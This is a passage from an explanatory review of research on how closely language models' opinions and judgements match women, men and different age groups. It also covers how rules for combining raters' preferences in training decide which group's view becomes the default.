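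A model that usually picks middle answers will seem closer to people who do the same, so differences in how strongly people express themselves might create false gaps between groups. To check, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always chose the middle of the scale. It matched some groups better than others, but not in a way that could explain the main results. This effect may have contributed to the results for Mistral Large and Claude Opus, which often chose middle answers.

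These differences between groups are all smaller than the gap between models and people. In OpinionQA, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found a similar gap when they compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on ten dimensions of personal values, such as tradition, security and achievement. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Most of that distance came from differences in average values. About half of a representative set of 21 models also varied less in their answers than the population of any country did.

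### Young and old

OpinionQA is often cited for the claim that models represent older people badly. Santurkar and colleagues list Americans aged 65 and over among the groups that all their models matched poorly. The base model davinci scored 0.795 for adults under 30, 0.791 for those aged 30 to 49, 0.785 for those aged 50 to 64 and 0.770 for those aged 65 and over. The gap of 0.025 between the youngest and oldest groups was about as wide as the model's widest gap by political ideology.

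The pattern is much weaker for text-davinci-003. Its scores for the same four groups were 0.700, 0.702, 0.696 and 0.698, so the oldest group did not have the lowest score.

Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the workers who rated responses for one of OpenAI's early post-trained models were 65 or over. That cannot be the main reason for the age gap, because the gap already existed in base models, which were not trained on such ratings. The gap was smaller in OpenAI's post-trained models, between 0.004 and 0.012, while AI21's post-trained model still had a gap of 0.029. Younger people may have written more of the text that base models learn from, which could explain some of the gap. The way the score works may also contribute.

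Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, looked at age in more detail. They gave six models, including the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, 249 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 categories, such as religion, security and economic values. They worded each question in eight ways and averaged the answers. They then compared the models with six age groups in each of 62 countries.

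For each category, they reduced the answers to three numbers that captured most of the variation and measured the distance between each model and each age group. They then ranked the age groups from 1 (closest) to 6 (furthest) and fitted a straight line through the ranks. A slope of 1 means that a model is closest to people aged 18 to 24 and further from each successively older group, and a slope of −1 means the reverse.

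In the United States, the slopes mostly indicated that the models' answers were closer to those of younger people, though happiness and well-being was an exception. At a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), 46 of the 78 combinations of model and category had a slope distinguishable from zero in either direction, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Only security and ethical values reached the threshold for all six models. The models' answers were also closer to those of younger people in China, but the pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

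Liu, Maturi and colleagues then tried to correct the lean by telling ChatGPT to suppose it was from a particular country and age group. For Americans, this brought no improvement in 8 of the 13 categories. It did help on some questions, such as radio news, which the model reported listening to more often when it answered as an older person, as older Americans do. But the researchers caution against assuming that an individual fits this pattern, since many older people get their news from social media. Later experiments have tested this kind of prompting more thoroughly.

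The European study found no general lean towards young people. Averaged over the ten models, alignment was lower for the youngest and oldest generations than for those in between. Wightman and colleagues call this a U-shape, though a chart of alignment scores would show an inverted U. The average does not describe the individual models well, because their patterns differ.

Averaging scores across models can hide which generation each model matches best. In an invented example, one model scores 0.70 for the youngest generation, 0.69 for the middle one and 0.64 for the oldest, while another scores 0.62, 0.67 and 0.68. The averages are 0.66, 0.68 and 0.66, so the middle generation has the highest. Yet the first model matches the youngest best and the second matches the oldest best, so the averages wouldn't help a young or old person choose between them.

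### Why the age results disagree

The studies cover different generations of models. The models that leaned most clearly towards the young were base models from before 2023 and the mostly small models in *The Generation Gap*. Even within OpinionQA, the age gap varied sevenfold between models, from 0.004 to 0.029. The ten recent models in Europe also differed from one another, so there is no reason to expect all models to have the same age lean.

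A model's lean towards one age group can vary by country because generations do not disagree about the same things everywhere. Older people may be more religious than younger people in one country and equally religious in another, so a model that gives secular answers would be closer to the young only in the first. OpinionQA and *The Generation Gap* both found a lean towards the young in the United States, but *The Generation Gap* found a weaker one in Ethiopia and Nigeria. An average across European countries could hide similar variation.

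The choice of questions has a comparable effect. A model has more chances to differ from older people in a survey with many questions on religion and sexual ethics than in one about happiness. Almost half the questions in the European study concerned personal values, such as loyalty to friends or the importance of being rich, whereas OpinionQA has many on American politics and technology.

The scoring method may matter most. Ranks ignore the size of a gap, as applying the method from *The Generation Gap* to the OpinionQA scores shows. For davinci, the four age groups, from youngest to oldest, rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in closeness, which gives a slope of 1. For text-davinci-003, they rank 2, 1, 4 and 3. The resulting slope of 0.6 would indicate a substantial lean towards the young, even though the best-matched and worst-matched groups were only 0.006 apart. Liu, Maturi and colleagues acknowledge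 that ranks discard this information, but respond that the values of the age groups differed significantly. However, with hundreds or thousands of respondents per country, even small differences can be statistically significant.

Distribution scores have a different weakness. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They repeated each question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results. In these averages, base models spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. For example, most Americans answer no when asked whether someone has given birth in the past year, but a base model answers yes and no about equally often.

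A model that answers at random will seem closest to whichever group is most divided. Suppose young people split 55–45 on a yes-or-no question and older people split 80–20. A model that picks either answer with equal probability scores 0.95 for similarity to the young and 0.70 for similarity to the old. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explained which groups models appeared to represent best, both on the census questions and on surveys from earlier research. If older Americans agree with one another more than younger ones do, it could also explain some of the age gap in OpinionQA's base models. Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the answer options as a check and found broadly the same pattern between groups, but shuffling does not remove the advantage that divided groups have.

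This problem is less serious for current commercial models, whose answers are far from random. Wightman and colleagues repeatedly resampled each model's 20 answers to see whether its most common answer would change, and in three quarters of cases it never did. But a model with one fixed answer tends to have the opposite problem, because it will seem closer to groups whose members cluster near that answer than to groups that are divided. The same difference between generations could make a random model seem closer to young people and a consistent one seem closer to old people.

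There is reasonably good evidence that the answers of models from 2023 and earlier lean towards those of younger Americans, though part of this lean may come from the scoring. The European results are the better guide to current models, and they show that the direction of the lean depends on the model. Finding out whether a particular model suits older people therefore requires testing that model and reporting the size of the gap as well as the ranking.

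### From questionnaires to conversations

Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. They describe a problem at work or ask for help with an argument, and the model's values show in what it recommends or leaves out. Multiple-choice tests are still useful because they put people and models on the same scale. Thousands of women and men have answered the same questions, so researchers can measure a gap of 0.01 and compare it with the gap by religion. They can also repeat the test on each new version of a model.

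Some of what the tests measure has nothing to do with opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that answer labels influenced all 43 models, and that smaller models were especially likely to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers asked GPT-2 for a person's sex, reversing the two options could change its answers from too many men to too many women. Wightman and colleagues avoided letters by asking for a number on a scale, but they kept the survey's original wording and order and asked only in English, although most respondents had answered in other languages.

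More fundamentally, a model's questionnaire answers may not predict how it responds to ordinary requests. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. One of their questionnaires was a 21-item version of the questionnaire that supplied the European study's personal-value questions.

For comparison, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests for advice or opinions, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and filled in a values questionnaire. Together, these showed which replies appealed to people with which values. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. They could then rank ten values by how strongly each appeared in a model's likely replies, and compare this ranking with the one from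 the questionnaires.

The two rankings had little in common. Their average correlation was 0.28 with the 21-item questionnaire and 0.31 with a 40-item one, where 1 would mean an identical order. The results of the two questionnaires correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.74. Among people, questionnaire results did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies and questionnaires were not simply measuring different things.

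Song and colleagues think that models recognise what a questionnaire is about. The socially desirable answer is obvious when an item describes someone who wants everyone to have equal opportunities, but not when a user asks for advice about a difficult relative. When they reworded the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models answered less consistently. Telling a model a person's demographic traits changed its questionnaire answers in realistic ways but had no such effect on its likely replies.

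This result weakens the case for using a gap in questionnaire answers to predict what models say in conversation, but it has limits. The researchers needed access to the models' internal probabilities, so they could not test closed commercial models such as Claude. They also scored existing replies instead of letting the models write freely. Response length may also matter. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares short and long responses, using OpinionQA questions among others, and reports that models express their values inconsistently across different uses.

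Researchers can also score free text directly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), researchers gave three recent models ten personal dilemmas, varying the user's country and language. They scored 840 responses for how far each favoured the individual over the family or group, and compared the scores with World Values Survey data from ten countries. The models were more individualist than the people surveyed, and the gap was largest in Nigeria. This lean was stronger in dilemmas about gender roles and marriage, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

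That study compared countries, not the women and men within them, but its results suggest that a questionnaire average could be misleading about marriage and gender roles. These topics take up only a small part of most general surveys, though they make up a large part of the personal advice people seek. A model could have a gender gap of 0.01 over a whole questionnaire and a much wider one when someone asks whether to give up a job to care for a parent. To test this, researchers would need the models' full responses to such dilemmas, along with women's and men's views on the same ones.

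## How women, men and age groups rate model responses

To train and compare models, developers rely more on people's ratings of model responses than on surveys of their opinions about subjects such as nuclear power or marriage. Raters may judge which of two answers is better or whether a reply is offensive. Women and men who disagree about politics may still rate responses similarly. In the ratings published so far, gender differences are small and change direction between datasets. Age differences are larger, but the studies that found them measured different things.

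### Which models younger and older people prefer

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a benchmark for which 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, so any difference between the conversations came from the models. After at least three turns, and typically six, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie on each of four criteria: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust, ethics and safety. They then chose an overall winner.

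The researchers recruited 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. To turn participants' choices into rankings, they estimated a skill score for each model and adjusted it for each group. If η is model A's adjusted score minus model B's for a particular participant, the predicted chance that this person prefers A is exp(η) / [exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν]. The chance of a tie is ν divided by the same total, so a higher ν means more ties.

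The statistical model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates how much groups differ in general and shrinks a group's adjustment towards zero when there is little evidence for it. This technique, called partial pooling, is also useful for auditing models. The researchers weighted the groups by their share of each country's census population.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

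If two rankings of 28 models were unrelated, a model's positions in them would differ by about 9.3 places on average. A shift of 2.8 places is noticeable but much smaller than that, so younger and older people still largely agreed about which models were better.

Older people also declared more ties. People aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of overall comparisons, and those aged 55 and over did so in 12.5%. On task performance, the share rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it was between 17% and 20% for every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness.

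### Limits of the HUMAINE results

HUMAINE's analysis did not include gender, so it cannot show whether women and men prefer different models. The researchers list gender among the traits they would like to add.

As in the survey comparisons, ranks can make small differences look large. For example, if ν is 0.22, about 10% of comparisons between equal models are ties. If η is also 0.1 among younger people and −0.1 among older people, younger people prefer A in about 50% of comparisons and B in about 41%, and older people do the reverse. The two models swap ranks between the age groups, although A's share of wins differs by only 9 percentage points. Many of the lower-ranked models in HUMAINE were too close to separate statistically, so several such swaps could move a model a few places.

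The rankings within each group are also somewhat noisy. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model on average. A win rate based on 160 comparisons has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Partial pooling reduces but does not eliminate this noise. Since these problems affect all three traits, the finding that age matters more than politics or ethnicity is more reliable than the figure of 2.8 places.

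Differences in what people asked could explain part of the age gap. If older participants asked more about health and younger ones more about technology, a model that was good at health questions would rank higher among older people, even if everyone judged each response the same way. Census weighting does not correct for this, or for ways in which people over 55 who take paid online studies may differ from others their age.

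Most of the judgements concern quality and style more than values. People requested information in about 72% of the conversations and personal advice in only about 11%. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties. Petrova and colleagues think that ordinary conversations rarely reveal these qualities, and recommend testing them with more specific scenarios. For example, an older person who preferred Gemini to Magistral may have liked Gemini's explanations better without preferring its values.

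All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that carefully chosen samples matter. They have released the data, so others can check the results.

### Whether a conversation is safe

Disagreements about safety are closer to disagreements about values. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In the more balanced of the dataset's two parts, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers then removed careless raters, which left 57 women and 47 men. Of these 104 raters, 49 belonged to Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older.

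The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. If a rater answered yes to any of these, the researchers counted that person's overall rating as unsafe. This rule can hide some disagreements. If women objected to bias in a reply and men objected to misinformation in it, both groups would count as rating it unsafe. About 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

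Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a chat in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Among Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. So did 67% of the oldest group and 55% of Generation Z, and 61% of women and 55% of men. With so few raters, the margin of error is about 19 points for the gender gap and 27 points for the gap between Black and White raters. Only the ethnicity gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

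Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES to look for patterns across conversations, giving them 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model gave each rater and each conversation a separate baseline, which keeps a few unusually strict raters or especially harmful conversations from being mistaken for a difference between groups.

They estimated an 89% chance that women and men differed at all in their safety ratings, but only a 38% chance that the difference was large. Ethnicity on its own also made no clear difference. Age had a much stronger effect, with a 94% chance of being large. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, according to the paper's discussion and its chart of the age effect. One passage in the results gives the opposite direction, probably by mistake. The lynching example was an exception to the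 overall pattern, with more of the oldest raters than the youngest calling that conversation unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared the raters' majority view of each of the 350 conversations with the judgement of Google's own safety experts, and the two differed on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. Recruiting equal numbers of women and men would not settle whether to follow the experts or the public.

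### What single traits miss

Gender has a weak overall effect in DICES, but the direction of the gap between women and men varies by racial or ethnic group. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men did, while among East Asian raters they reported fewer. These differences partly cancel out when raters are compared by gender alone. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 53.5% lower than those of White men.

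*GRASP* (2023) uses the American part of DICES to measure how distinctive each group's judgements are. A score above 1 means a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Millennials, the most distinctive age group, scored 1.052, and men scored 1.071. Latino raters scored 1.139, the highest of any ethnic group. When the analysis combined gender and ethnicity, White men scored 1.262.

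These results need some caution because the groups are small. Only 25 of the American raters were White, counting both women and men, and Homan and colleagues had only 24 East Asian raters in the combined data. Dividing people into more groups also makes it more likely that one will look distinctive by chance. The model used by Homan and colleagues did not include country as a separate trait, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect differences between India and the United States.

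Adding combinations of traits did little to improve predictions of ratings. The model explained about 60% of the variation with or without them, but other measures of fit improved slightly, so combinations may still matter for particular groups.

HUMAINE provides limited evidence on the same question. Its rankings assume that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up, and Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on ties. In the United States, combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups, but combinations of age and ethnicity accounted for 41%. Even for age and ethnicity, the largest departure from simple addition was only 2 percentage points. They did not test the assumption on the rankings, so a model could suit, say, older Black Americans better or worse than its separate scores for older Americans and Black Americans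 would imply.

More recent work recruits raters by combinations of demographic traits. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) does this for image-generating models, with ratings covering 1,000 prompts, and also finds that these traits are a useful guide to differences in what people consider harmful.

### Whose judgements of offensiveness models match

DICES shows how people differ from one another, but a model's own judgements may also be closer to those of one group. This matters because companies use language models to moderate content and label data. Earlier studies disagreed, even when they used the same ratings. In the POPQUORN dataset, Sun and colleagues found that models' judgements were closest to those of women and White people, while Schäfer and colleagues did not find that they were closer to those of women.

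In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared three models' ratings with about 220,000 human ratings from five datasets of offensive language or hate speech. They asked each model the same question the human raters had answered. They averaged women's and men's ratings of each post separately, then calculated how closely the model's ratings correlated with each set of averages. The table shows these correlations for GPT-4o mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

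| Dataset | Ratings | Men | Women | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 4,417 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 12,088 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,349 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o mini was slightly closer to women in four datasets and slightly closer to men in the fifth. Only the gaps in the two largest datasets were statistically significant, and they ran in opposite directions. The other two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar, leaned the same way as GPT-4o mini in each dataset. The gender gap was never more than 0.05 for any of the three.

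Some of these gaps also depended on how the researchers summarised the ratings. In POPQUORN, Gemini was closer to women when they averaged each group's ratings and closer to men when they used the majority rating. But when they used averages, all three models were closer to White raters than to Black raters in every dataset, by up to 0.25 for GPT-4o mini.

### Difficulty, sensitivity and agreement

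In most of these datasets, different people rated different posts, so a model may match one gender's ratings more often than the other's for reasons other than gender. Suppose a model matches 80% of ratings on easy posts and 40% on hard ones, whoever the rater is. If 75% of the posts men rate are easy, but only 50% of the posts women rate are, the model will match 70% of men's ratings and 60% of women's. The American part of DICES avoids this problem because everyone rated every conversation.

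Alipour and colleagues therefore tested whether the gaps remained after controlling for the post's difficulty, the rater's sensitivity, and how close the rating was to the average for the rater's gender or ethnic group. They measured difficulty by how evenly raters' answers to a post were spread over the options, and sensitivity by how offensive a rater found a post compared with others who rated it. The regression also included the rating itself, because a model that rates most posts offensive will match people who do the same.

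GPT-4o mini gave exactly the same rating as a person about 60% of the time. Without the controls, it was about half a percentage point less likely to match a woman than a man. With them, the gap was about 0.9 points. The gap between Black and White raters also grew, from about 1.7 points to 2.8, so the controls did not explain the demographic gaps. However, they predicted matches far better than demographic traits did. Adding them raised pseudo-R², a measure of how well the regression fits the data, from 0.015 to 0.213.

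The small lean towards men in this regression seems to conflict with the table, where GPT-4o mini was closer to women in four of the five datasets. One reason is that the two largest datasets contain about 91% of the ratings, and the model was closer to men in the larger one. The regression also counts exact matches with individuals, whereas the correlations use group averages. When the gap is this small, its direction can depend on how much each dataset counts and how agreement is measured.

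The jump in pseudo-R² may exaggerate how much the controls explain. Alipour and colleagues calculated difficulty from the same human ratings that the model's answers were meant to match. If raters split evenly between two answers, no single answer can match more than half of them, so difficulty is almost bound to predict mismatches.

If women find some posts more offensive because they have experienced more harassment, controlling for sensitivity would remove part of the gender difference the researchers wanted to measure. An auditor would want a comparison without the control, to see how well a model serves women as they are, and one with it, to see whether gender matters among equally sensitive people.

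Alipour and colleagues did not test age, although all five datasets recorded it. They chose gender and ethnicity because the datasets coded them consistently and had enough people in each category. They also noted that few of the offensive posts targeted people because of their age. It is therefore unclear whether a model's apparent match with younger or older raters would remain after applying the same controls.

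### Which differences recur

These ratings show no consistent gender difference. The overall effect of gender is uncertain in DICES, and the direction of the difference changes between the offensiveness datasets. According to Alipour and colleagues' review, an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with the DICES raters found no clear alignment with any gender or ethnic group. This fits the survey comparisons, in which models matched women and men almost equally well.

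In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, women rated safety measures as more important than men did, which makes the weak gender effect in DICES more surprising. The two findings are compatible, because a person can want strong safeguards in general without judging a particular reply more harshly. A developer therefore could not infer from the survey that women would flag more of a model's responses.

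Age had a substantial effect in both HUMAINE and DICES, but on different judgments. HUMAINE recorded which models people preferred, mostly for quality and style, while DICES recorded what they considered unsafe. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Older people in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey cared more about safety measures, yet younger raters in DICES were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Both age results could reflect stage of life or generation. Only DICES compared age directly with gender, so the evidence that age matters more than gender comes from 252 raters.

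The most consistent demographic difference in these studies is by ethnicity, with models closer to White raters than to Black raters on offensive language. Women and men within ethnic groups may also differ, but researchers need larger samples to confirm this. They also cannot tell from ratings alone how much any of these differences would change a model's behaviour. For that, they have to train models on different groups' judgements, as one team did with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

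## What combining preferences does to a gender or age difference

Preference training usually pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, which gives each response a single score even when women and men disagree about it. The rule for combining preferences determines how that disagreement affects the result. A worked example shows how the main rules treat a modest gap by gender and a wide gap by party.

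In an invented example, people choose between answers A and B to two questions. The first is whether parents should read a young teenager's messages, and 60% of women and 45% of men prefer A. The second is about taxes, and 85% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans prefer A. Each group makes up half of the people asked, so 52.5% overall prefer A on each question.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for reward models described earlier, A's lead in reward is the natural logarithm of the share who prefer A divided by the share who prefer B. With pooled data, that is ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.10, on both questions. Training on each group separately would give A a lead of 0.41 among women and −0.20 among men, but 1.73 among Democrats and −1.39 among Republicans. The pooled rewards therefore don't distinguish the mild disagreement between women and men from the deep one between Democrats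 and Republicans.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call a trait such as the rater's gender "hidden context" because it affects the comparisons but is not given to the reward model. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half, 77% for the harmlessness half, and only 53% for the two combined. The method can therefore detect hidden context, but a developer would still need to know the raters' genders to find out whether gender was the cause.

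### How a slim majority becomes the default

The next stage of training adjusts the language model towards higher rewards while keeping it fairly close to the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(*k* × reward). Here *k* sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model.

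If the starting model gives A and B equally often, a lead of 0.10 has these effects:

| Strength of optimisation (*k*) | How often the trained model answers A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

At high strength, the model gives the answer preferred by a 52.5% majority almost every time. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave B nine times out of ten, *k* would have to exceed 22 before A, the majority's answer, became more common.

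Some developers amplify the majority's preference before this stage. Halpern and colleagues note that many training pipelines collect several judgements of each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. With five raters per comparison, the majority would choose A about 55% of the time, which would nearly double A's lead in reward to 0.19.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears. It proposes "preference matching", which changes the part of the formula that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that the model gives each answer about as often as people prefer it. In the example, the model would answer A 52.5% of the time, which is distributional pluralism.

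### Who gets the answer they prefer

The max-min rule chooses the behaviour that makes the worst-served group as well off as possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies it to language models. A third option is to give each group the answer most of its members prefer. The table shows the average percentage of each group who get the answer they prefer under each of the three approaches.

| Rule | Women | Men | Average by gender | Democrats | Republicans | Average by party |
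|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 85 | 20 | 52.5 |
| Max-min (A half the time) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tailor to the group | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | 85 | 80 | 82.5 |

If the model answers A with probability *p*, it serves a fraction 0.4 + 0.2*p* of women and 0.55 − 0.1*p* of men. Raising *p* helps women and hurts men, so the worse-served group does best where the two fractions are equal, at *p* = 0.5, which is the max-min result. For the parties, the fractions are 0.15 + 0.7*p* and 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which are also equal at *p* = 0.5.

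Whenever two groups' majorities favour different answers, the max-min rule amounts to a coin toss, even if the groups divide 51–49 and 49–51. When both majorities favour the same answer, the rule always gives that answer, however far apart the groups are. In the abortion poll described earlier, for example, most women and most men favoured legal abortion, so the 9-point gap between them would not affect the rule's answer.

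The coin toss lowers the average by 2.5 points on both questions, but it helps Republicans on taxes much more than it helps men on teenagers' messages. The share of Republicans who get their preferred answer rises from 20% to 50%. The share of men who get theirs rises from 45% to 50%, and the share of women falls by 10 points.

A less drastic option is to maximise the average while setting a floor for every group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of such rules that includes max-min as a special case. With a floor of 40%, the model could still always answer A on teenagers' messages, because 45% of men prefer it. On taxes it could answer A only two thirds of the time, which would serve 40% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats. Unlike max-min, a floor distinguishes a group that is slightly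 worse off from one that is badly served.

Another approach measures how far each group falls short of the best result it could have had. No single answer can serve more than 60% of women or 55% of men. A rule that minimised the largest shortfall would answer A two thirds of the time, leaving women and men each about 7 points short. When the groups are political parties, it would answer A 54% of the time and leave both 32 points short. The shortfall is a useful measure of how much groups lose by sharing a single default.

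### What this means for steering by gender

Tailoring by gender adds 5 points to the average, but it hurts almost as many men as it helps. Women get the same answer as before. Every man's answer changes from A to B, which suits the 55% of men who prefer B but not the 45% who prefer A, so eleven men gain for every nine who lose. On taxes, by contrast, four Republicans gain for every one who loses.

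Tailoring also requires the system to identify the user's group. If it identifies gender correctly two thirds of the time, tailoring serves 52.5% of people, the same as always answering A. At lower accuracy, it serves fewer. Tailoring by party needs only 54% accuracy to match giving everyone the same answer.

Both gaps in the example are wider than usual. Pew's 2019 survey found average gaps of 6 points by gender and 39 by party. With those gaps and the same 52.5% overall support, tailoring would add half a point by gender and 17 points by party. With a 6-point gap, tailoring to each gender's majority makes a difference only if overall support is between 47% and 53%, because outside that range most women and most men favour the same answer.

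Tailoring answers to a user's gender therefore helps little on most questions, and a user who gets the wrong answer because of it may reasonably object that gender was the reason. Asking users what they want, or letting them say so, could in principle serve everyone in the example. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring to individuals can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

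### Who does the rating

The default also depends on who supplies the comparisons. If 70% of the raters are men, the share preferring A on teenagers' messages is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 60% = 49.5%. A's reward then falls slightly below B's, and strong optimisation makes B the default even though men's and women's preferences haven't changed.

This takes a large imbalance. Men would have to be more than two thirds of the raters, or about 92% with a typical 6-point gap. On taxes, a pool that was 54% Republican would be enough. An uneven mix of women and men is therefore most likely to matter on closely divided questions with an unusually wide gender gap, such as nuclear power.

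A developer can correct the balance by giving each woman's comparison a weight of 5/3 and each man's a weight of 5/7, which restores the 52.5%. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, so 1,000 weighted comparisons are only about as precise as 840 unweighted ones. Even without weights, a question needs about 1,500 independent comparisons to reduce the margin of error to A's 2.5-point lead, so chance may determine many defaults on closely divided questions.

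Weights also get complicated when developers balance several traits. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a population's opinion is a weighted sum of its groups' opinions only if the groups don't overlap. Women and people over 65 overlap, so the developer has to work with smaller groups, such as women over 65, or estimate the weights another way.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose openly how to combine preferences, using social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions. They suggest recruiting raters the way organisers recruit citizens' assemblies, so that the sample represents everyone an AI system affects. They also propose training a model to predict individual ratings from a rater's traits, applying it to a representative set of people, and combining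 the predictions by an explicit rule. The developer would then have to state the rule and the weights, which ordinary training leaves implicit.

Weighting raters conflicts with anonymity, the democratic principle that swapping two voters' ballots should not change the result. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this principle should apply to AI feedback. There is a good case for weights that correct a skewed sample, because without them the people who signed up as raters count for more than everyone else. It is harder to say whether the weighted sample should match the whole population or the people who use the chatbot.

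### When there are more than two answers

With only two answers, a reward model gives the higher score to the one that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more answers, ordinary preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

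Borda count can reverse a majority. Suppose raters on teenagers' messages also see C, a clumsier version of B. 52.5% of them prefer A to C, the same share that prefers A to B, and 90% prefer B to C. A's average stays at 52.5%, while B's rises to about 69% (the average of 47.5% and 90%). The reward model now ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

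A different problem arises when majorities contradict one another. This can happen when three age groups of equal size rank three ways for a chatbot to handle a contested question.

| Age group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | Take a side | Present several views | Decline |
| 35 to 54 | Present several views | Decline | Take a side |
| 55 and over | Decline | Take a side | Present several views |

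Two thirds of people prefer taking a side to presenting several views, two thirds prefer presenting several views to declining, and two thirds prefer declining to taking a side. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce this loop, because each option would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle.

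In this case, the reward model would give all three options the same score and predict a 50–50 split for every pair. The mix of raters could then decide the outcome. If under-35s were 40% of raters and the other groups 30% each, taking a side would have the highest Borda count, even though 60% of raters would rather the chatbot declined than took a side.

Voting rules handle cycles in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner. A maximal lottery chooses a random mixture of options that no other option or mixture beats on average. With age groups of equal size, it would choose each option a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback uses the same idea to train a model, searching for the response policy that is hardest to beat in pairwise comparisons. In the two-answer example,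 this method would always choose A because A beats B outright, so it would not protect men or Republicans.

Cycles need at least three options and a particular pattern of disagreement, and real age groups are much less uniform than these. A cycle along age lines is therefore possible but probably uncommon.

### Strength of feeling

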